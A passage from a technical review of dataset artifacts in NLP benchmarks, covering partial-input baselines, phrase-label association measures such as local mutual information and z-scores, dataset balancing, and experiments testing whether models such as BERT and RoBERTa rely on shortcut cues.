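| MultiRC | 78.0 | 74.5 | 61.9 | 61.7 | 50 |
| RACE | 68.8 | 62.0 | 43.2 | 41.0 | 25 |
| SWAG | 85.4 | 82.6 | 68.9 | 71.7 | 25 |

On SWAG, the model keeps 81% of its score when the passage contains only function words, and 84% when there is no passage at all. Across all five tests, function words add at most 3.7 points over an empty passage, and on two tests they slightly lower the score. The retained score comes from the question and the options, which were left unchanged. An empty history would provide the same kind of baseline for the MultiWOZ experiment.

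In two of the tests where the model extracts its answer from the passage, it can also gain points by guessing a common answer, as it can with "centre" in MultiWOZ. On most of these tests, a model given only function words scores poorly (an F1 of 5.8 on DuoRC, 7.8 on HotpotQA and 17.4 on the first SQuAD), since the deletion usually removes the answer. But on the second version of SQuAD it scores 50.2, or 61% of the full score. About half the questions in that version have no answer in the passage, and the model scored by replying "no answer" to nearly everything. On the questions that do have an answer, its F1 was 0.4. On CoQA the model scores 53.0, and a fifth of the questions take a yes or a no, which are also safe guesses.

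Retraining matters here too. For three of the distortions, Sugawara and colleagues also trained on the altered passages, and compared the average share of the original score that survived:

| Passage | Altered in testing only | Altered in training and testing |
|---|---|---|
| Content words only | 89.2% | 92.5% |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 78.5% | 91.8% |
| All words shuffled | 61.6% | 80.1% |

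When words were shuffled only within their sentences, training a model on shuffled text recovered well over half of the score it had lost. There is no equivalent score for a model trained on function words, so such a model might gain more from them than the 3.7 points reported above.

### What people can do with the same words

Sugawara and colleagues conclude that most questions the model already answers don't require grammatical or complex reasoning. But a correct answer from reduced text isn't always a shortcut, since people can understand telegrams even though they leave out most function words. To tell shortcuts from justified answers, the researchers took 20 questions from each of SQuAD and RACE that the model had answered correctly with the full text, and checked whether a person could find a reasonable basis for the answer in the altered passage.

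With content words only, people could solve all 20 SQuAD questions and 19 of the 20 from RACE, slightly more than the model, so the deleted words were redundant. With all the words of a RACE passage shuffled, people could solve 6 of 20 questions and the model solved 15. Sugawara and colleagues conjecture that the model solved the others using a bias in the answer options and their relation to the passage, which human readers couldn't find. The samples are tiny, but a gap of nine questions out of 20 is unlikely to be due to chance.

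Researchers could run the same check on MultiWOZ by giving people a database and a history reduced to "I need to" and asking them to write the clerk's next message. If these people name the right entities about as often as SimpleTOD does, the reduced history probably still contains what the user wants, or the right names are easy to guess.

Sugawara and colleagues also trained and tested BERT on text in which every word was replaced by its part of speech and a number, so that "Lourdes" became something like "noun 25" in both passage and question. BERT still reached an F1 of 61.2 on the first version of SQuAD. A reader who knows no English could do something similar by finding where the question's symbols appear close together in the passage. On ARC, MCTest, RACE and SWAG, the model's score fell to between 25% and 29%, roughly chance.

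### Language models and answer options

Step 3 is impractical for the large language models of 2026. Hardly anyone outside the companies that make them has the training data, and nobody will retrain such a model on half of it to audit a benchmark. Researchers can instead prompt a finished model with the answer options but not the question, or train a small classifier on the options alone.

Balepur and colleagues (2024) examined how language models answer multiple-choice questions without seeing the question. As Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) recount in *Judging by the Cover*, Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on answer options alone, and it scored 83% on a version of TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA is a widely used test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. In this version, each question has one true and one false answer, so chance is 50%.

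A language model can do well on an options-only test because it knows the facts. If the options are "The Earth is round" and "The Earth is flat", anyone who knows the answer can choose it without seeing the question. Options-only scores on factual tests therefore reflect both knowledge and shortcuts, and a better model will score higher even if the options contain no artifacts. Hypothesis-only tests on SNLI hardly have this problem, because a sentence about a woman selling sticks is neither true nor false without its premise.

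Namjoo and colleagues avoid this problem by using a classifier with no factual knowledge. For each answer, they compute six numbers: how many negations it contains, whether it starts with one, how much it hedges, its length in words, the average length of its words, and how varied its vocabulary is. A logistic regression on these numbers, which never receives the question, tells true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time on pairs it was not trained on. Negation contributes most to this accuracy, which falls to 62.5% without the negation count.

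The result is also easiest to dispute for negation, because TruthfulQA asks about misconceptions and a truthful person would often begin with "No, ...". Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that style shouldn't reveal so much about the right answer in a general test of truthfulness. That seems right for a test whose score people read as a measure of honesty or knowledge, since a model can learn to sound like a debunker without knowing what is false.

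They ran the same six features on 13 other benchmarks. Because some of these have unequal numbers of right and wrong answers, they compare them by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 0.5, and TruthfulQA scores 0.715. The extremes are far apart:

- HaluEval QA, a test for spotting invented answers, has an AUC of 0.973. The invented answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3.
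- MedHallu, a medical test of the same kind, has 0.821.
- MultiNLI has 0.641 and SNLI 0.591.
- BoolQ (0.525) and PIQA (0.509) are close to chance.

HaluBench has the same problem as HaluEval because it took 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from it word for word. The figure for SNLI is modest, but a classifier that reads the words of the hypotheses gets twice the chance score on that dataset. The audit's six features detect only the crudest artifacts, so a dataset that passes may still fail a slightly better audit.

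To repair TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to the leak, which left 476 of 790 pairs and lowered the AUC to 0.528. They ranked 14 open models on the remaining pairs and on the full set, and the two rankings correlated at 0.915, toward the low end of what random subsets of the same size give. So the artifacts seem to distort the order of the models only mildly on this benchmark, though they make each score harder to interpret.

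### A fake-news corpus where everyone gets 99%

In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited a popular collection of about 45,000 real and fake news articles on which published classifiers routinely score above 98%. The real articles all come from Reuters, and the fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier given only the "subject" field reached an F1 of 1.000, because real and fake articles have no subject labels in common.

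Verma deleted that field, the agency's name (present in 99.2% of real articles and 0.04% of fake ones) and thousands of duplicates. F1 fell from 0.9935 to 0.9814. A classifier given only the headlines still scored 0.9265, while one that labels every article fake would score about 0.63 on the cleaned corpus.

Verma then deleted the 1,000 words that the classifier had weighted most heavily, such as "said", "video" and "getty" (from photo credits). This is roughly the reverse of a frequent-phrase ablation, which keeps a chosen set of words and removes the rest. F1 was still 0.926, because the two kinds of publisher differ so much in style that almost any large sample of their words will identify them. If the cues in MultiWOZ are spread as widely, random phrases would do about as well there as frequent ones.

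The classifiers had learned little about truth. On LIAR, a separate set of political statements checked by journalists, Verma's models ranked false statements above true ones only slightly more often than chance (AUC between 0.54 and 0.57), and none beat a rule that always predicts the more common label. The difference in length may explain some of this failure, since LIAR's statements average 18 words while the articles average 415.

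### Evidence that was never there

In fact verification, dataset makers sometimes remove part of the input themselves. A model receives a claim and some evidence and has to decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is insufficient to decide. The easiest way to create examples with insufficient evidence is to leave the evidence field blank or insert a fixed placeholder, but a model can then learn to identify these examples by the placeholder.

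Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained three BERT-like models on scientific claims, using a placeholder in place of evidence for every claim whose label was "insufficient evidence". On a test set built the same way, all three models had an F1 of 1.000 for that label. On a test set that replaced the placeholders with related passages that didn't settle the claims, all three scored 0.000 in all five training runs. About a third of the test examples have this label, so a model that always predicted it would have scored about 0.51.

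Qiu and colleagues changed how the examples were made and tested whether the skill carried over. This differs from a partial-input baseline, which removes parts of finished examples. They chose placeholders as an extreme case and don't claim that they are realistic. Models trained on unrelated passages, a more natural choice, did only a little better. On 54 examples that human annotators had confirmed as insufficient, these models recognised 22%, while those trained on placeholders recognised none.

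A larger language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recognised 96% of the 54 cases before training on the task, partly because it answered "not enough" too often. After fine-tuning on placeholder examples, it recognised 1%. Pretraining had given the model a usable skill, and at most a few thousand carelessly made examples were apparently enough to replace it with a shortcut.

### Effects against chance

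The tests above use different metrics and have different chance levels, so their raw scores aren't directly comparable. A fairer measure is the share of the gain that remains, calculated as for MultiWOZ above but with the chance score in place of $F_0$. The table shows this share for scores from Feng and colleagues, Sugawara and colleagues, and Verma, and for one more dataset, from *Adversarial NLI* (2019), built to be difficult for models.

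| Dataset | Input kept | Chance | Reduced | Full | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Hypothesis | 34.3 | 70.1 | 88.3 | 66% |
| SWAG | Options | 25 | 62.1 | 85.4 | 61% |
| MCTest | Passage and options | 25 | 61.6 | 87.8 | 58% |
| RACE | Options | 25 | 34.9 | 68.8 | 23% |
| ARC | Options | 25 | 29.9 | 52.7 | 18% |
| Fake news (F1) | Headline | 63 | 92.7 | 98.1 | 84% |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | Hypothesis | 33 | 41.5 | 43.0 | 84% |

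The range is wide even among multiple-choice tests. The table omits TruthfulQA because the audit has no comparable full-input score, and MultiWOZ because its chance level is unknown. On TruthfulQA, six features of style are enough to get 38% of the way from chance to a perfect score.

The last two rows have the same share for very different reasons. A classifier that sees only headlines gets most of the way to a nearly perfect score, so models can do well on that benchmark by using shortcuts. On the third round of Adversarial NLI, the hypothesis-only model keeps 84% of the gain because the full model gained so little. The test was too hard for RoBERTa in 2019. The training data weren't the problem, since the same data produced a model that scored about 86% on MultiNLI.

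## Counting which phrases go with which answers

A partial-input test can show that part of the text predicts the answers, but it doesn't identify the words responsible. A researcher can find them by counting how often each phrase occurs with each answer, which requires no neural network. Yang and colleagues rank the trigrams in MultiWOZ in three ways to decide which ones their training method should remove.

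We can compare the rankings on an invented set of 1,000 conversation turns. The clerk's reply contains "Cambridge" in 300 turns, a base rate of 30%. The user's message contains "I need to" in 400 turns. The reply contains "Cambridge" in 200 of those 400 turns (50%) and in 100 of the other 600 (17%).

### Three rankings

The simplest ranking orders trigrams by frequency, without using the answers, and keeps the top 10%. Suppose "I would like" occurs in 500 turns and Cambridge follows in 150 of them, which matches the base rate. The phrase is useless for predicting Cambridge, but it still ranks above the less frequent "I need to". So a phrase's inclusion in the frequent-phrase ablation is not evidence that it predicts anything.

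The counts also depend on where in a conversation a phrase occurs. Yang and colleagues create one training example for every word of every reply, and each example includes the conversation so far. If a conversation has seven replies of 15 words each, "I need to" in the opening message appears in 105 examples, while "That is all" in the closing message appears in only 15. If they counted over these examples, as a footnote suggests, the frequency list over-represents phrases that people use to open conversations.

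The second ranking uses *mutual information*, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For trigrams A and entities B, Yang and colleagues write it as

$$I(A;B)=\sum_{A,B} p(A,B)\,\log\frac{p(A\mid B)}{p(A)}.$$

The whole sum is a single number for the dataset, so it can't rank anything. The pseudocode in the appendix makes clear that they score each trigram–entity pair by its own term in the sum, keep the top 10% of pairs, and collect the trigrams. In the example, "I need to" and Cambridge occur together in 20% of turns, "I need to" occurs in two thirds of the turns with Cambridge, and it occurs in 40% of turns overall. With logarithms to base 2, the pair scores

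$$0.2\times\log_2\frac{0.667}{0.4}\approx 0.147\ \text{bits}.$$

"I would like" now correctly scores zero. But a single term can't give a phrase a high score for making an entity less likely. If "That is all" occurs in 200 turns and Cambridge follows in only 10, the phrase is a good sign that Cambridge won't follow, yet the pair scores −0.026 and ranks at the bottom. The phrase could still make the list through an entity that becomes more likely after it. But if many entities each become slightly more likely, no single pair will score highly.

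Yang and colleagues introduce the third ranking to deal with this. They compare the distribution of entities when the trigram is present, P, with the distribution when it is absent, Q. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* measures how far both are from their average, M:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P;Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{M(x)}+\tfrac12\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}.$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero when P and Q are the same and 1 bit when they have no entity in common. If we group all entities other than Cambridge together, P is (1/2, 1/2), Q is (1/6, 5/6) and their average M is (1/3, 2/3). The divergences of P and Q from M are about 0.085 and 0.102 bits, which average to 0.093 bits. "That is all" scores 0.119, so it now ranks above "I need to".

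The drawback is that P and Q get equal weight however rare the phrase is. If one user mentions "my aunt's birthday" and the reply happens to contain Cambridge, that trigram scores 0.494 bits from a single turn, five times as much as "I need to". Weighting P and Q by how often the phrase is present and absent would prevent this, and the score would then be exactly the mutual information between the presence of the phrase and the entity. For "I need to", that is 0.091 bits, close to the divergence because 40% is close to half. The printed algorithm has no minimum count, though the code may have one.

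### Local mutual information

The score for a single pair is called *local mutual information* (LMI). Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, took it from earlier work by Evert and applied it to FEVER, a popular fact-verification dataset. They write the ratio as p(label | phrase) / p(label), which has the same value by Bayes' rule. They chose LMI because ranking by p(label | phrase) alone favours rare phrases.

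The word pair with the highest LMI for refuted claims is "did not". In the training set, 83% of its occurrences are in refuted claims, compared with 90% for "yet to". Most of the top ten pairs are negations, which Schuster and colleagues attribute to the way annotators altered true claims to produce false ones. But LMI multiplies by frequency, so common phrases can rank high despite weak associations. "To be" ranks eighth with only 50% of its occurrences in refuted claims, just ahead of "unable to" with 88%. *AmbiFC* (2021), which describes another fact-checking dataset, also attributes some high scores to frequency rather than to giveaway cues.

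A dataset with many thousands of phrases will also contain some strong associations by chance. *Fool Me Twice* (2021) therefore checks whether the same phrases rank highest in the training and development data. Many do in FEVER, but in the paper's own dataset, written by players of an online game, no giveaway phrase appears in both lists. The paper's LMI for "did not" in FEVER is nearly six times the value Schuster and colleagues report, presumably because the counts were prepared or normalised differently. LMI values from different papers are therefore not safe to compare.

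Counts and partial-input tests tend to agree on these datasets. On FEVER, a BERT model that sees only the claim is right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always giving the most common label. *FEVEROUS* (2021), a later dataset, monitored associations between words and verdicts throughout annotation and found no strong ones. Its claim-only model scored 58%, compared with 56% for the most common label. The source of the claims probably matters too. *FaVIQ* (2021) builds its claims from questions people asked when looking for information, and reports much lower LMI scores than FEVER.

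Yang and colleagues don't print such a table for MultiWOZ. They report only that after "I need to", the probability of Cambridge "substantially exceeds chance level", and they give neither the probability nor the chance level. If chance level means an equal share for every entity, this is weak evidence, because some entities are much more common in MultiWOZ than others. In the invented example, an equal share among ten possible entities would be 10%, so even "I would like" would seem to predict Cambridge. The probability should instead be compared with the 30% base rate. A small table of the ten highest-scoring pairs, with their counts, would settle the question.

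### A significance test for single words

All these rankings have a top 10%, even in a dataset with no artifacts. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a significance test instead, which provides a threshold. For a word that occurs n times, with a share $\hat p$ of those occurrences under one label, they compute

$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}},$$

where $p_0$ is the share to expect if the word carries no information. For "I need to" and Cambridge, this is (0.5 − 0.3) / √(0.3 × 0.7 / 400) ≈ 8.7. Gardner and colleagues set $p_0$ to an equal share for each label. On SNLI, with its three balanced labels, that is the same as the base rate.

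A test of all 28,000 words in SNLI used a significance level of 0.01, divided by the number of words to correct for running so many tests. A word needs a z-score of about 5 to pass at that level. A word that occurs 100 times passes if 57% of its occurrences are under one label, while one that occurs 10,000 times needs only 36%.

A very large number of words pass. Gururangan and colleagues had ranked SNLI's words by pointwise mutual information, with an arbitrary cut-off to exclude rare words. On balanced data, this amounts to ranking them by $\hat p$. That ranking finds "nobody", which occurs with "contradiction" 99% of the time according to *No More Distractions* (Chen, 2024). But it misses common words that occur only slightly more often with one label, such as "for" and "to", the two words with the highest z for "neutral".

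The table applies the measures to the invented turns, with one more phrase, "train to Ely".

| Phrase | Turns | Cambridge follows | LMI (bits) | Divergence (bits) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I would like | 500 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I need to | 400 | 200 | 0.147 | 0.093 | 8.7 |
| That is all | 200 | 10 | −0.026 | 0.119 | −7.7 |
| train to Ely | 100 | 90 | 0.143 | 0.361 | 13.1 |
| my aunt's birthday | 1 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.494 | 1.5 |

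Frequency, LMI, divergence and z each put a different phrase first. In this example z gives the most sensible order, since it requires both a strong association and enough occurrences to establish it. (The negative value for "That is all" would be +7.7 if the label were "anything but Cambridge".)

The test assumes that occurrences are independent, which is doubtful for dialogue. If the 400 turns with "I need to" came from only 60 conversations, and each conversation was about only one town, the effective n would be 60 and z would fall to 3.4, below the threshold for SNLI. An analysis of MultiWOZ should therefore count conversations rather than turns.

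A high z also doesn't mean a large bias. Gardner and colleagues model a biased annotator as someone who draws examples from an unbiased source but rejects a fraction r of those that pair a certain word with the "wrong" one of two labels. The word then occurs with the other label 1/(2 − r) of the time. If r is 0.1, that is 53%, and the word needs about 9,000 occurrences to reach a z of 5. In a dataset a tenth of the size, it would occur 900 times and have a z of 1.6. In this model, the bias becomes easier to detect as the dataset grows, but it doesn't get larger. Gardner and colleagues write, however, that datasets deviate more from the ideal as they grow, and they do find fewer significant words in a random 24% of SNLI than in the full dataset.

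### Which correlations are spurious

Gardner and colleagues count every significant correlation between a single word and a label as spurious. They call a task a *competency problem* if no single feature on its own gives any information about the label, and claim that language understanding tasks are competency problems. Their main example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. Most reviews that contain it are positive, but anyone who knows English also knows about negation and sarcasm, so they wouldn't judge a review by that word alone.

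They accept that the correlation is real and that a system built only to sort reviews should use it, but they object to treating the resulting score as evidence of understanding. So they disagree with their critics partly about what a benchmark is for.

They also make an exception in a second experiment, which uses sentences such as "We ate spaghetti with forks", where a parser has to decide whether the last phrase belongs to the verb or the noun. The combination of "have" and "of" is strongly associated with the noun, but they explain in a footnote that this isn't an artifact, because "of" hardly ever attaches to "have" in English. That seems right, but the judgment comes from knowing English, not from the test.

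Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, makes this objection in general form. If reviewers in some dataset like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with positive reviews. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" keeps the sentiment positive, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" makes it negative. Other reviewers might also dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as an insult. Only the correlation with "pizza" is likely to fail on new data, but the two correlations can look identical in a table of counts.

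Eisenstein then works out what would make every word uninformative in a tiny grammar of reviews. Pizza and sushi would have to get equally good reviews. Negation would have to appear in exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so half of the positive reviews would use phrases like "isn't disappointing". People don't write like this, and a larger grammar would need more such coincidences. On this view, a feature must correlate with the label to be spurious, but not every correlated feature is spurious, and deciding which ones are requires knowledge of the task.

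Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two probabilities to make the decision. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that an example's label would change if something else replaced the feature. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would change that label to this one. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, and they call such features irrelevant. The word "not" in an inference problem scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, because a model needs it to find the answer but can't find the answer from that word alone.

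A feature can also be necessary for finding the right answer and still have an inflated correlation with it. Negation produces contradictions, but *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that the two are correlated in crowdsourced data and not in text written under more natural conditions.

The phrases in the invented example differ in the same way. A user who typed "I want to" instead of "I need to" would get the same hotel in the same town, so "I need to" is irrelevant to Cambridge in the sense of Joshi and colleagues. "Train to Ely" is different, because a traveller in Cambridge who wants a train to Ely does need one that leaves from Cambridge. It also has the highest z in the table, so a procedure that deleted phrases in order of z would delete the most useful one first. Using the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency would prevent this, but estimating them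 takes a lot of work because a person has to judge the altered examples. Joshi and colleagues suggest that knowledge of the task is often enough.

### The limits of balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that adding or removing examples until no single word predicts the label can't remove all spurious correlations. Their example is a training set of four texts: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set is balanced. A model can still memorise the four pairs, and will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

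Balancing pairs of words would prevent this, but the same problem would recur with triples. Balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn, since no text would predict its own label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether a good stopping point exists in between. They concede that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation, so their argument is against perfect balance, not balancing in general.

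Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that some of these correlations are worth keeping. In 2022, "Joe Biden" was a sensible answer to "Who is the president of the U.S.?", although a mention of 2019 or of *The West Wing* would have changed the answer. Speakers leave most of the context unstated, so listeners need defaults. A booking clerk in Cambridge who hears "I need to get to the station" should assume the one in Cambridge. They make an exception for social stereotypes, where they see good reason to discourage the default.

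Balancing seems to work best on irrelevant features. Joshi and colleagues balanced the labels in MultiNLI separately for hypotheses with and without a final "!!", and for sentence pairs with high and low word overlap. They then trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on the other. With "!!", the model did about equally well on both groups. But a model trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, even though overlap had not predicted the label in training. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the high- and low-overlap groups require different skills. Low-overlap pairs often require knowledge of the world, for example that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place. If "I need to" is as irrelevant to the town as "!!" is to entailment, balancing it should do little harm.

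Balancing every word in a dataset is hard because there are so many. Chen balanced ten words in SNLI by repeating examples with the rarer labels, which added about 47,000 examples to the original 550,000. The highest z fell from 80, for "sleeping", to 58, for "control", which Chen had not balanced.

Alternatively, examples can be edited by hand. Gardner and colleagues derive, under strong assumptions, that the edits should change the label about half the time. In an edited version of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the median rate was 43%, and almost no word remained significantly associated with an answer. In an edited set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the artifacts were as strong as before. This is expected, because a word that the editor leaves in place becomes equally associated with the opposite label.

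### From a cue in the data to a shortcut in the model

A reliable count shows that a model trained on the data could use a cue, but not that it does. Gardner and colleagues partly tested this by giving a model trained on SNLI a single word as the premise or hypothesis and leaving the other field empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher with the high-z words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. They warn that one-word inputs are very unnatural and that the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

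Schuster and colleagues took 239 claims with evidence from FEVER and wrote a second claim and second piece of evidence for each, so that every claim occurs once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it. No phrase in the claims can then predict the label. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on FEVER's development set to 58.3% on the new set, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the drop may be because the new sentences are harder in other ways, but most of it is probably because cues that worked on FEVER no longer did.

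Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test for "I need to" and Cambridge. The test would use conversations in which the user opens with "I need to" but the correct town isn't Cambridge, and check whether SimpleTOD still answers "Cambridge".

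## Whether full-input models rely on the cues that an ablation finds

Three claims are easy to confuse when a model trained on phrases like "I need to" scores nearly as well as one trained on whole conversations:

- The phrases predict the answers in the data.
- A model that receives only the phrases can score well.
- A model that receives whole conversations uses the phrases.

Counts are evidence about the data, while a frequent-phrase ablation measures how well a model does when it receives only phrases. If that model beats one with an empty input, the phrases must also predict the answers. But the only evidence the ablation gives about the model trained on whole conversations, which is the one somebody might deploy, is its score, and that doesn't show whether the model relies on the phrases.

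### Two rules with the same score

Suppose every user in a collection of dialogues is going to either Cambridge or Ely. Those going to Cambridge always type "I need to see the colleges", and those going to Ely always type "I want to see the cathedral". A model names the right town every time, whether it is trained on only the opening words ("I need" or "I want"), only "colleges" and "cathedral", or the full messages. In a frequent-phrase ablation, the model therefore keeps 100% of the score, whichever words the full model relies on.

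| Message | Right town | Rule based on the opening | Rule based on the noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| I need to see the colleges | Cambridge | Cambridge | Cambridge |
| I want to see the cathedral | Ely | Ely | Ely |
| I need to see the cathedral | Ely | Cambridge | Ely |
| I want to see the colleges | Cambridge | Ely | Cambridge |

The rules disagree only about the last two messages, which never occur in the training set or in a test set from the same source. To find out which rule the full model follows, researchers have to write those messages and test the model on them.

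In some real examples, the cue conflicts with the rest of the input, so the gap between the full-input and ablated scores is slightly informative. On SNLI, models score about 20 points higher with the premise than without it, so the full-input model must use the premise at least sometimes. On MultiWOZ, SimpleTOD's gap was 1.47 points of Entity F1, which rules out very little. Even a large gap doesn't limit how much the model uses the cue, because the model could follow the cue wherever it works and use the rest of the input only where it fails.

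### Editing the premise by hand

*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) compares a model to a person who learns a task from examples that make cheating possible. The person has to cheat if the teacher removes the context, but may still learn to do the task properly if the context is there.

To test this, they trained RoBERTa-base on SNLI, once with hypotheses only (70% accuracy) and once with full examples (91%). They then chose test examples that the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting classifier labeled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain artifacts. They rewrote each premise to change the correct label but kept the hypothesis the same.

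One hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". The original premise contradicts it, because the girl is walking an ox through a lush green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, which changes the correct label to entailment. A model that relies on the hypothesis will still answer "contradiction".

Srikanth and Rudinger edited 50 examples for each of the six possible changes of label. One of them made the edits, and the other labeled the new pairs without seeing the intended answers. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The full-input model had these accuracies on the edited examples:

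| Original label | New label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |

The average is 73%. The word-counting classifier scored 16%, so the edits hadn't simply introduced new giveaway words. Srikanth and Rudinger also edited 300 examples of a related task, in which a model decides whether an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. The full-input model got about 75% right, although a model that saw only the extra sentence had scored well above chance on the original data.

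A model that ignored the premise could not have done this, so the experiment refutes the claim that SNLI models ignore the premise entirely. The cues could still have some influence. The model was right on 91% of ordinary test examples, and probably on more of these before the edits, since they were easy for simpler models. The edits therefore lowered its accuracy by about 20 points or more. Some of this drop may come from harder sentences and some from the old cue.

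The 42% is the best evidence that the cue still matters. The model recognises entailment 90% of the time when the hypothesis was originally a contradiction, so entailment isn't hard to recognise in general. Perhaps the wording of neutral hypotheses strongly biases the model towards "neutral". Or neutral hypotheses may contain details, such as people's motives, that a one-sentence caption can't easily establish. Srikanth and Rudinger's title is stronger than their conclusion, which is that models overcome the artifacts "in many, but not all, cases".

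### Swapping in a random premise

Writing 600 careful edits is slow, and researchers have to repeat this for every new dataset. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) automates the edit by replacing the premise with one from a randomly chosen example. For instance, "The other men were shuffled around" might be paired with "The dog barked". The two sentences are unrelated, so the right label is almost certainly neutral.

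The test has four steps:

1. Run the full-input model on the original examples and keep those where its answer is not "neutral".
2. Replace each premise with a random one from the same part of the dataset.
3. Run the model again and count how often its answer changes. This percentage is the model's *attentiveness*.
4. Repeat with five random premises per example and average.

Elazar and colleagues replace the premise with a random one instead of deleting it. The full model was never trained on empty premises, and a random premise is at least an ordinary sentence.

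The method requires random pairs to be unrelated. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 pairs from each of ten datasets. The expected change of label was right for at least 92% of the pairs in each dataset, and for all 50 in six of them. They had to drop SNLI because "neutral" was right for only 70% of its random pairs. SNLI's premises are photo captions, and readers assume that two captions about "a man" describe the same man. For example, if one caption has a man pointing at a chalkboard and the other has a man hiking over rough terrain, readers take the pair as a contradiction.

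For five of the datasets, the table compares the best score from one part of the input alone with the range of attentiveness across the fine-tuned models. These models came from six families (BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and three versions of T5). RTE, MultiNLI and WANLI are inference datasets. In the other two, the model decides whether two questions (QQP) or two sentences (PAWS) mean the same thing.

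| Dataset | Most common label | Best score from one part | Attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 52.7 | 63.2 | 97.0–100 |
| WANLI | 48.3 | 55.7 | 97.8–99.8 |
| MultiNLI | 35.4 | 61.7 | 46.9–81.8 |
| QQP | 63.2 | 78.8 | 97.1–99.9 |
| PAWS | 55.8 | 58.6 | 78.7–100 |

MultiNLI has the largest advantage from partial input and the lowest attentiveness. The model with 46.9% is a small version of T5 that had hardly learned the task. Its accuracy was 60.9% with both sentences and 56.4% with the hypothesis alone. But good models also had low attentiveness. BERT-large, with 86.3% accuracy, kept its answer for 36% of the random premises. In five of the six families, the larger model was more accurate but less attentive than the smaller one, so a rising benchmark score does not guarantee that a model relies less on the hypothesis.

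QQP shows that models don't necessarily use a cue in the data as a shortcut. A model given only one of the two questions beats always guessing the most common label by almost 16 points, yet the full-input models changed their answers at least 97% of the time.

Elazar and colleagues give more prominence to another example, SQuAD 2.0, where "question-only" models score up to 98.5% and full-input models are still about 98% attentive or better. The 98.5% isn't good evidence of a cue in the questions, though, which weakens the comparison. The question-only models also received a passage, a random one with the right answer inserted somewhere in it. Finding a phrase that doesn't belong is easy, which is presumably why DeBERTa-large did better on this task than with the real passage, where it scored 89.6%.

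### How far the two tests disagree

Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that models use the premise, while Elazar and colleagues conclude that models trained on MultiNLI are inattentive to it. But RoBERTa-base, the only model in both studies, had similar results in each. When Srikanth and Rudinger changed the right label to neutral, the model's answer changed to neutral 76% to 78% of the time. When Elazar and colleagues inserted random premises, the model changed its answer 73.4% of the time. The datasets and measures differ, so the match is partly coincidence. Still, much of the disagreement seems to be about whether responding to these changes about three quarters of the time is enough to conclude that a model uses the premise.

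Each test also misses something that the other can detect. Elazar and colleagues discard every example that the model first labels neutral, so their test can't detect a model that keeps answering "neutral", which is where RoBERTa did worst in the hand-edited set. They also point out that a model could score almost perfectly by checking whether the two sentences share words, since randomly paired sentences rarely do. This may explain some of the high scores on QQP.

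Low scores have the opposite problem, because they can come from unfamiliar input even when a model doesn't rely on the cue. The two sentences in a MultiNLI neutral pair were written about the same situation, so a model trained on MultiNLI has seen few pairs as unrelated as a sentence about a barking dog and one about men. PAWS is the clearest case. Its pairs were made by scrambling words, so the two sentences usually share most of their vocabulary, and one sentence alone reveals almost nothing about the label. RoBERTa-large still labeled unrelated sentences as paraphrases about a fifth of the time. It can't have learned much of a one-sentence shortcut from this data, so the unfamiliar input probably caused these errors.

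Elazar and colleagues also added random pairs, labeled neutral, to MultiNLI's training set. T5-large's attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy stayed at 89.3%. The model may have stopped relying on the hypothesis, or it may have learned one extra rule about unrelated sentences and otherwise kept relying on the hypothesis as before. Testing the retrained model on hand-edited premises would help to distinguish these explanations.

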